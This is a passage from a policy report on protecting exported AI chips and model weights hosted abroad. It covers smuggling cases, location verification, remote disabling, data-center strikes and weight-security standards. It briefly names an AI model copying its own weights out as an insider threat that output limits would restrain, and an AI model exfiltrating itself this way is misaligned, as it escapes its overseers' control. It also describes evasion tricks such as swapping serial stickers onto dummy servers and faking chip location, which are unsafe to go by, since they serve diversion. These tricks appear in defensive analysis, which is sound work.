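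The first two conditions are easy to enforce because the tests and the sales records are in the United States, and BIS can stop the shipment if something is wrong. Security at a data center in China is harder to enforce because American officials would have great difficulty inspecting the site without Chinese permission and would have to rely on documents from the buyer. The United States has had the same problem with nuclear exports, where its position was strong before the export and weak afterward.

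Congress has considered technical controls on the chips. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location before export. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had moved to an unapproved place or user, or that someone had tampered with them. These requirements would reveal some diversions that an operator wanted to hide, but they would not improve the guarding of a data center or place any duty on the host government.

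### Who has to do what

| Rule or arrangement | Who has the duty | Security terms | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10 (never enforced) | Data center operator | Guards, vetting, cybersecurity, transit, chip counts, audits | Loss of approved status, chips or licenses |
| Government arrangement for national validated end users (never enforced) | Host government | None specified | Loss of status for companies that depend on it |
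| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and data center operators | Limits on customers; no physical security | License denial, penalties, export restrictions |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Exporters and listed recipients | Listed recipients only; other export controls still apply | Removal from the list, penalties |
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | Both governments | General commitments on diversion and misuse | Diplomacy, withdrawal of favorable treatment |
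| Sales to China, January 2026 | Exporter, with requirements for the recipient | Testing, volume limit, physical security, customer screening | License denial, penalties |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Exporter | Location checks, reports of diversion or tampering | Penalties under export law |

The operator and the exporter have nearly all the duties. This is an advantage over the nuclear arrangement, because BIS can act against a careless data center company without going through the host government, and most such companies depend on American suppliers. Duties are easiest to enforce against an American cloud company, which has assets, executives and other business within reach of American courts, and hardest to enforce against a state-backed foreign company that already has enough chips.

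The rules are weak on things only a host government can do, such as sending soldiers to repel an attack, prosecuting thieves, admitting foreign inspectors and refraining from seizing the hardware. The November rule's warning to countries that tolerate evasion gives them a reason to cooperate on one of these problems. But it is a US threat that commits those countries to nothing, and it does not cover protecting a data center against attack or theft.

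## Could binding standards protect exported chips from diversion, seizure and attack?

Binding standards could protect exported chips from burglary, but burglars play almost no part in the known smuggling cases. Owners and dealers resell the chips, and the guards work for the owner. Counting and locating chips therefore helps more than fences do, provided that someone other than the owner does it. If the host government seizes a site, its earlier promise gives the United States grounds to retaliate but does not bring the chips back. An agreement can limit the damage from missiles and drones but can't guarantee that a site will survive.

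### How restricted chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a common Nvidia data center GPU.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. For the second, it estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one handles. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling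 is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

The larger case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside "fixer". Supermicro itself is not a defendant. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and supplied false records stating that it was the end user, and a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least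 $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the fixer pleaded guilty in October 2026 and that the co-founder denies the charges.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its order should have looked odd from the start, because the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

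An FBI investigation led to the arrest of a California business owner in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Taiwan has also indicted nine people over forged documents for server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

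Some of the trade is on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each. The group also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

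Customs records suggest that a host country could find more diverted chips if it looked. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it is large enough to justify an investigation.

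Every known diversion in Epoch AI's collection went through middlemen. Physical protection would not have prevented any of them, because the people who moved the chips had authorized access to them. A list based on export cases would probably miss an ordinary burglary, but a burglary of $2.5 billion worth of servers seems unlikely.

Using chips remotely requires no smuggling and was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and attributes most of it to domestic companies and to chips that Chinese users access through the cloud. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

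### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company, is the other large case on Epoch AI's list. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's stock in late 2025. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, or 37 percent of the total. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

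The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The department has not proved in court that any of the 50,000 chips reached China. US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the company imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Those chips may have come through Aivres, a server maker that Epoch AI names as another of Megaspeed's suppliers. If so, a chipmaker can't enforce a ban alone when other companies sell servers containing its chips.

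Even in the account most favorable to Megaspeed, the manufacturer had to search warehouses to locate more than a third of $4.6 billion worth of its chips. The nuclear regime addresses this kind of accounting failure through safeguards, in which an outsider checks the state's own accounts.

Here, by contrast, the suspect is a company, and the host government could be an ally against it. Singapore is prosecuting the head of Aperia, another Nvidia customer, who has pleaded not guilty. A binding obligation could require every host country to make diversion a crime, examine re-exports of servers and share customs data with Washington. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material already has similar terms on theft. Such terms for chips would help most in countries with honest customs officers and do little where officials profit from the trade.

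### Counting and inspecting chips

To check for diversion, inspectors compare a company's list of its chips and their locations with what is in the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments could start such inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. The main obstacle is that the host country and the company must both let the inspectors in.

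The Supermicro case shows how counting servers can fail to detect diversion. Prosecutors say that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work, while the real ones were already in China. They allege that, before a Commerce Department inspection, a security camera recorded the fixer and a broker who worked with the defendants as they loosened serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies.

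A secret cryptographic key inside a chip is a better identifier than a sticker, which identifies only the box it is on. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the inspector checks the reply against the manufacturer's records. A dummy can't produce the right reply, and neither can a real chip with a different key. But the test works only when the server is running, so unopened servers in a warehouse should concern inspectors more than servers in operation.

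Inspectors do not need to test every server to detect large-scale diversion. Suppose a company declares 10,000 servers and 1,000 of them are dummies. An inspector who tests 50 at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only 100 are dummies, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take roughly 300 tests. Sampling is therefore poor at exposing the loss of a few machines, but such losses matter less.

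Inspections also work better without warning. The defendants had dummy servers ready because they knew that inspectors were coming. Inspectors should also speak to people with no stake in the answer, as the two data center operators in the Megaspeed case showed. Many chip owners rent space in someone else's data center, and the operator knows whether the machines are there.

Cameras, searches and weighing at the exits are closer to nuclear practice. They would probably catch an employee leaving with a GPU in a backpack, but they would catch the owner only if somebody else controlled the recordings. Even then, a dishonest owner could hide working chips among the broken ones sent out for repair or disposal. If 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, more than 400 would leave every month. To detect the hidden chips, an inspector would need to see a matching record at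 the repair shop.

### Checking location from a distance

Location verification could cover the long periods between inspections. In the best-known method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer.

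The method has a serious weakness. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location. The owner could load the key into a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer on time while the real chip worked in China. Preventing this requires tamper-resistant hardware, and they thought existing chips might not withstand a determined state. The check can also show only that a chip is in Malaysia, not which building it is in, though this is an advantage for customers who don't want to reveal more.

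A chip that does not respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in storage. An agreement would have to specify how long a chip can go without responding before its owner must explain, and when an inspector must visit. Without these rules, a smuggler could evade the checks by disconnecting the chips.

The Chip Security Act would let companies verify chips' location by inspecting sites, by attestation or by signals of this kind. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not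 respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses signal delay and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Still, the system shows that location checks work on a commercial scale, at least with customers who cooperate. Software that the customer installs is easier to deceive than a check built into the chip, and Nvidia could drop the requirement, which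 is only company policy.

Congress may soon require such checks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that leaders had agreed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act may be one of them, since Newsroom America had listed it among three bills under consideration in November.

None of these checks detects remote use, because the chips stay where they should be. Someone has to examine customer records to catch it, and a host country can help by requiring data centers to identify the companies that rent from them.

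### If the host government takes the site

Physical protection relies on the host government, so it offers no defense against officials who arrive with a decree and a police escort.

A host government could take control of a data center without seizing it. It could order the operator to serve particular customers, refuse visas to American engineers or interrupt the electricity until the company gave way. Brookings warns that host countries may gain such leverage over American decisions, and that the cost of moving a data center would make it hard to escape. Threatening these measures could be enough, especially if American AI companies had come to rely on the site.

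Under its nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the United States can respond to a serious breach by ending cooperation and demanding the return of what it supplied, though it must pay for what it takes back. Similar terms for chips would establish in advance that seizure is a breach and how the United States may respond. That would make retaliation easier to justify to allies and courts, and a host that wants more chips would have to weigh the loss of future deliveries. But a government that had just seized a data center would be unlikely to return the chips because an agreement required it. The agreement would deter seizure most while the host is still waiting for deliveries.

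A research reactor in Tehran shows how little influence a supplier may keep over nuclear equipment it exports. The United States supplied the reactor, which opened in 1967, and stopped sending fuel after the 1979 revolution. The reactor stayed in Iran, and Argentina eventually supplied new fuel.

The loss of fuel did at least hamper the reactor for years. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier who stops deliveries can eventually stop the plant, unless the owner finds another source. Chips need only electricity and cooling, and the host controls both. Cutting off support would hurt more slowly, as the new owner lost software updates, spare parts and the manufacturer's engineers, and the hardware became dated. But if 5 percent of the chips failed each year without replacement, about 86 percent would still be working after three years. Any government that could run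 freely available AI models on them would have a useful asset.

Remote disabling could limit what a government gains by seizing chips. *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), an article in the Thai newspaper Post Today, reports that Nvidia is preparing a remote shut-off system alongside its location tracking. How well such a system would work after a seizure depends on its design. If the chip stops only when it receives a command, the host can defeat it by unplugging the network cable. A stronger design makes the chip stop unless it regularly receives fresh permission from the manufacturer, so unplugging the cable would eventually shut it down. If each permission lasted 30 days, a government that seized the site would get at most 30 days of use.

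An expiring permission would make chips more like a reactor that only one supplier can refuel. The permission has to be difficult to forge and the chip difficult to modify, because the government would have plenty of time to work on the hardware in its own laboratories. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, a secure processor attached to the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

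Requiring chips to regularly renew their permission to run would create serious problems. A network failure that outlasted the permission would shut down a data center that had followed the rules, possibly during a war, when the host country needed it most. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could disable chips around the world or keep seized ones running. Longer permissions would make accidental shutdowns less likely but give a hostile government more time to use seized chips. The host would also have to trust the US government not to shut chips down in a trade dispute. Governments could fairly object to depending on American goodwill for their hospitals and banks, so an agreement would need to limit shutdown to defined events, such as seizure.

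Disabling the chips wouldn't remove files from the site's storage, so it wouldn't protect model weights the host had already copied.

### The strikes of March 2026

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, gave data center owners their first serious experience of war damage. On March 1, 2026, Iran launched drones in response to the US-Israeli campaign against it. Drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged its infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from fire suppression. The attacks disrupted services used by businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

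According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In April, disruption at a second group of facilities in Bahrain took AWS's whole region there offline. In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

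The permanent losses became clear only in September. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers with independent power, so that a fire or power failure in one should leave the others running. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, while work continued on the other two. In Bahrain, AWS could not restore data held only in that region, because the damage had spread across several zones and was more than the design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

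The zones were designed for accidents, which usually affect one place at a time, but an enemy can choose to hit several. Customers with a copy in another country kept their data, while those who had relied on a second building in Bahrain lost theirs.

### Why the Convention does not cover armies

A treaty modeled on the nuclear one would not have made these strikes a breach. The 2005 Amendment excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict because international humanitarian law, the law of war, governs them instead. A state whose army shells a reactor during a war therefore does not breach the Convention. The exclusion does not make such attacks lawful, and the Amendment expressly does not authorize force against peaceful nuclear facilities. The host must still guard its sites against thieves and saboteurs during a war.

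A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks that could release dangerous radiation from nuclear power stations, though neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it. Data centers have no equivalent protection. They are off limits as civilian property, but one that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target. Iran made this kind of argument for striking Bahrain, though its claim may or may not be true. A bank's data is at greater risk in a data center that also serves an air force.

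A military occupation can leave a state unable to carry out its nuclear security duties, as happened at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. Russian troops captured the six-reactor plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 after fighting that started a fire in a training building. Both countries were parties to the Convention and its Amendment. Ukraine was responsible for protecting the plant, but its regulator could no longer enforce its rules there, and the plant's guards had faced a force that no design basis threat would require them to defeat. Ukrainian staff continued to run the reactors under Russian control.

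The plant later lost its outside power several times and had to run cooling equipment on diesel generators. The IAEA stationed experts there from September 2022. At the UN Security Council in May 2023, its director general asked both sides to observe five principles, including not attacking the plant or basing heavy weapons there, but he had no means of enforcing them. The experts could give outsiders independent reports of shelling and damaged power lines, but they could not stop either.

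Russia had a reason to be cautious at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant because a large release of radiation could have contaminated its own soldiers and territory. Destroying a data center would pose no such danger. An occupying army could also move and reuse chips more easily than a reactor.

### Reducing the damage

Brookings concludes that no negotiated agreement with a host country can guarantee the physical safety of the hardware. This is also true of nuclear sites, whose operators prepare only for a defined threat. An agreement on data centers should be judged by how much it could reduce the chance of a successful attack and the resulting losses.

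Only governments can provide air defense, and an agreement could commit the host to include data centers in its plans, but the protection would be partial. If an enemy sends 20 drones and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, two get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 12 percent (0.9²⁰). Improving the defense to 99 percent raises that chance to 82 percent, but the enemy can respond by sending more drones, which are cheap compared with many of the missiles that shoot them down. The host will also have airports, refineries and cities to defend, and may not put a foreign company's servers first. Brookings raises the possibility that the United States would then have to extend its own security commitments to protect the sites.

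Hardening can reduce the damage from each hit. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities and drone jamming, but doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm or protect the outside power supply. Attackers can disable a site without reaching the chips, because it can't run without its transformers, generators or cooling until someone replaces them. But losing a transformer is much better than losing the data hall. Walls around outdoor equipment, spare transformers stored elsewhere and fire suppression that doesn't soak the servers could turn a permanent loss into months of repairs. An agreement could require these measures, and inspectors could check them as easily as they check a fence.

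Dispersal limits the loss from any one attack, and the AWS experience suggests spreading sites and backups across countries as well as cities. Inference is well suited to dispersal because many smaller sites can each answer users' questions. Training a leading model works best with a huge number of chips in one place, and the 5-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi would concentrate them much more than AWS did. Dispersal also increases the risk of theft, since each additional site that holds a model's weights is another place to steal them from.

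Siting rules would cost the least if negotiators agreed on them before construction. They could keep data centers away from military bases, which helped to make Bahrain and the Emirates targets, and put military customers in separate buildings. They could also require sites to be beyond the range of a likely enemy's short-range drones, although Gulf countries can't change their distance from Iran. In those countries, the most important decision is how much to build, because a supplier that could withstand losing a site would depend less on the host's promise to defend it.

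## Could binding standards protect model weights hosted abroad?

Binding standards could make model weights much harder to steal from a data center abroad, and would probably stop most criminals and dishonest employees. They would do less against the intelligence services of a leading state, and least against the host government, which may be able to order the operator to hand the weights over. Nobody can recover every stolen copy, so a standard has to prevent the theft or interrupt it before the whole file leaves the data center.

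### Why copying strains the nuclear model

A thief can copy weights remotely and leave the original in place, so guards and inventories may not reveal the theft. The signs are in the logs the operator keeps of who opened the file and how much data left the building.

Recovery doesn't help either, because a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The copy keeps working whatever happens to the original.

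*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, identifies one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta, which had given its weights to approved researchers, and the French company Mistral, which had given its weights to early customers. Each additional holder, including a data center abroad, is another place from which weights can leak.

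Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the model's cost. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Defenders of model weights have one advantage over defenders of plutonium, because weights go out of date. Plutonium stays usable in a weapon for thousands of years, but a leading AI model may be ordinary within a year or two. A defense that only delays a thief is therefore more useful for weights than for plutonium.

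### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to define five security levels for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and corresponds to a class of attackers, much as a nuclear site's design basis threat does.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
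|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, restricted software for using them, a program against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
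| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. An agreement requiring SL2 would therefore rest on more settled expert opinion than one requiring SL4.

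The levels are also less reliable abroad than at home. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. It warned that organizations would have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. Measures that meet SL4 in Virginia could fall well short of it in a country where the local security service can enter the data center at will.

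RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft adds requirements to NIST 800-53, the federal catalog that BIS also used for Supplement No. 10. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

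The main addition is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single facility that alone have direct access to the weights. The enclave sits inside a network with no internet connection and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if attackers have secretly taken over the software. The limit would also restrain an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which the task force counts as a kind of insider threat.

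Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Sending a new model from an enclave in Texas to one in the Gulf would therefore resemble a nuclear shipment, with couriers, a secret timetable and an agreed moment for transferring responsibility. Losing a drive would be far less serious than losing plutonium, as long as the key traveled separately and stayed safe.

The physical requirements come mostly from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete, windowless enclosure. Pairs of interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, and shielding contains the faint radio signals that computers give off. Wireless devices are banned. Only people with the company's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present, as in the inner area for Category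 I nuclear material.

The alarm rules set a response time of 5 minutes where sensitive material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. Supplement No. 10 allowed 15 minutes at every site with a perimeter alarm. Operators can't lock a running server in a safe, so the 5-minute rule is probably the closer match for data centers.

Current practice falls well short of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the ordinary processor beside them, and that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify a site, and its authors ask whether that provides meaningful assurance. They also haven't agreed on how to hold background checks for staff who aren't US citizens to the American standard, which would matter at almost any foreign site.

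A more basic difficulty is that the draft is meant mainly for companies using AI for their own research, while most data centers abroad would sell model outputs to customers over the internet. They could not comply, because the draft prohibits outside connections. RAND likewise thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A treaty requiring commercial data centers to meet SL5 would demand protection that security experts do not yet know how to provide.

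### Storage and output limits in Supplement No. 10

Supplement No. 10, published as BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, set more modest rules that a commercial site could have followed. The rules covered only the most advanced models, under a classification that BIS has since removed, and exempted weights that a developer chose to publish.

An operator could store such weights in the United States or one of its close partners. It could also store them in most other countries if the facility met the supplement's security rules and a company from the United States or a partner country owned or ran it. The United Arab Emirates was not on the partner list, so an Emirati company could not have kept its best model in a building in Abu Dhabi that it both owned and ran, though an American cloud company could have kept its own best model in the city. The rule kept weights away from foreign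 companies but did not protect them from the host country's government.

Operators also had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. They had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine how much data each one needed to send out for its proper purpose, and enforce that limit.

Stricter rules applied to any interface whose permitted rate would allow the weights to be copied out in six months or less. For a model with 1 terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second (1,000 billion bytes divided by 15.8 million seconds). An ordinary 100-megabit internet connection is about 200 times faster and could transfer the same file in less than a day.

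Under the rule, any interface allowed more than 63 kilobytes a second could offer only a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering questions, and needed a thorough review. A chatbot that writes 40 words a second to each user sends each of them about 200 bytes a second, so it would reach the threshold with a little over 300 simultaneous users. The rule allowed such a service but forbade an equally fast connection for general use, such as one that let an administrator copy files.

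The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful defense that would barely affect legitimate use, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each side may be right about a different kind of site. A research enclave with a few dozen users can work under a tight cap, but a popular service sends out so much text that any cap on the total has to be loose, so most of its protection has to come from restricting what the interface can send.

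Output limits fit the nuclear model of detection, delay and response better than any other measure for protecting weights. The limit slows a theft, monitoring detects it, and the operator responds by cutting the connection. As with a vault, the delay is worthless without monitoring. At a limit of 63 kilobytes a second, an operator who noticed a leak after a week would have lost about 38 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the file, which would be of little use without the rest.

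The supplement's test has two weaknesses. It applies to each interface separately, so an operator with ten interfaces, each running at 50 kilobytes a second, would pass, although together they could carry a terabyte in 23 days. The enclave cap in the SL5 draft avoids this because it limits everything that leaves. The test also protects less if developers learn to make strong models smaller, since a 100-gigabyte model would reach the six-month threshold at only 6 kilobytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their own cap works only while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

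### Protecting weights inside the chip

Operators can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only within a protected part of the chip, which the machine's owner and operating system can't read.

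The protection depends on a check called attestation. Before the developer sends the key, the chip uses a secret built into it at the factory to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. If the proof fails, the developer doesn't send the key, and the data center has only an encrypted file. A developer in California could in principle run its model in a data center it doesn't own or trust.

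Tying model weights to particular hardware would be a large improvement over the nuclear position, since no supplier can ship plutonium that works in only one reactor. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it too immature for production use. The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 are especially serious abroad, because a chipmaker that excludes physical attacks from its security claims is assuming that the people in the building are friendly, and a hostile host could keep the hardware indefinitely.

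Tamper-resistant hardware addresses that problem. When sensors in or around the chip detect an attempt to open it, the hardware erases the keys. The SL5 draft calls for this protection wherever the data is unencrypted, including in the parts of the chip that do the calculations. It also calls for encrypting the links between chips. Supplement No. 10 required only mechanisms to "detect and defeat tampering", without specifying them.

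These features are still largely goals. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, audit protocols seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells security assessments, but the outside experts set the ranking.

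Chip designers have to include such features before manufacture, and the SL5 draft warns that they take years to develop. The chips now going to the Gulf will probably run for several years without them. A binding standard could require better hardware in later shipments, but chips already installed would still lack these features.

### Keeping the strongest weights at home

The surest way to prevent theft of model weights from a foreign data center is not to send them there. The United States could bring highly enriched uranium home from foreign reactors, but it can't reliably recall weights, because a host that deletes a file can't prove that no copy remains. The decision to keep weights at home therefore has to come before the first transfer.

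Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet. Light in a fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel from the eastern United States to Abu Dhabi and back, about 11,000 kilometers each way. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but it would matter more for live conversation or controlling machines.

American export law has generally allowed this arrangement. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server but cannot download it. The November 2026 rule narrows this position for companies from embargoed countries. Supplement No. 10 also allowed operators to sell access to a model, but they needed authorization from BIS to train a model in the most advanced class outside the partner countries.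 They could adapt an existing model there if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used for the original training.

Keeping the strongest weights in the United States has drawbacks. Running them there uses American electricity, and a shortage of electricity is one reason companies went abroad. A host government that provides land, power and capital may also want the best models inside its own borders, so that it can't lose access to them in a dispute with Washington. A compromise would be to keep the newest models in the United States and run older or weaker ones abroad, since their theft would do less harm.

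Staff knowledge at the site also matters. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and know-how behind AI models, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation that no output limit would stop. A site that only answers customers' questions needs few people with this knowledge, and a site that trains new models needs many more. This is a further reason to be stricter about training abroad than about inference.

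### What a host government's promise adds

An operator can build the enclave, limit the output and buy the right chips without help from the host government. The government's promise is useful for what the operator has no power to do.

To vet staff, the SL5 draft uses a disclosure form modeled on the one for American security clearances, interviews for the most sensitive jobs, and rescreening every 13 months at the highest level. The draft nevertheless calls private vetting inherently limited and raises the question of whether government involvement is necessary. A host government could check applicants against its own files, but helping to choose staff would also let it place its own people among them. Its files may also contain little about the applicants in a country like the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners.

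Police response is more straightforward, though a 5-minute response time requires stationing armed officers nearby. Those officers could also help a hostile government enter, so the enclave has to be secure against them too.

A binding duty to prosecute or extradite people suspected of stealing weights, like the one in the Convention, could deter employees and criminals inside the host country and oblige the police to preserve evidence. It would have little effect on an attacker working from a third country, and convicting a thief would not recover the stolen weights.

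Gekker's experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from theft or sabotage as the top priority. Deterrence depends on showing who was responsible, which is easier when the host shares its evidence.

A host could also promise to restrain its own intelligence services, but such a promise is hard to check because spying is secret and deniable. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither would use hacking to steal commercial secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw fewer intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A Gulf state has more to lose than China did, because it depends on the United States for its next delivery of chips. The United States already treats the Emirati government as trustworthy in some respects, and BIS described its July 2026 rule as a way to give trusted parties there secure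 access to sensitive technology. But while inspectors can count chips after they are delivered, they can't tell how many copies of a model's weights exist.

### Legal compulsion by the host

A host government might get the weights without stealing them. A court or ministry could order the operator to hand over the weights or the keys, and perhaps forbid it to tell anyone. An American company would then have to break either local law or its obligations at home. Its local employees would be in the worst position, since they could go to prison for refusing.

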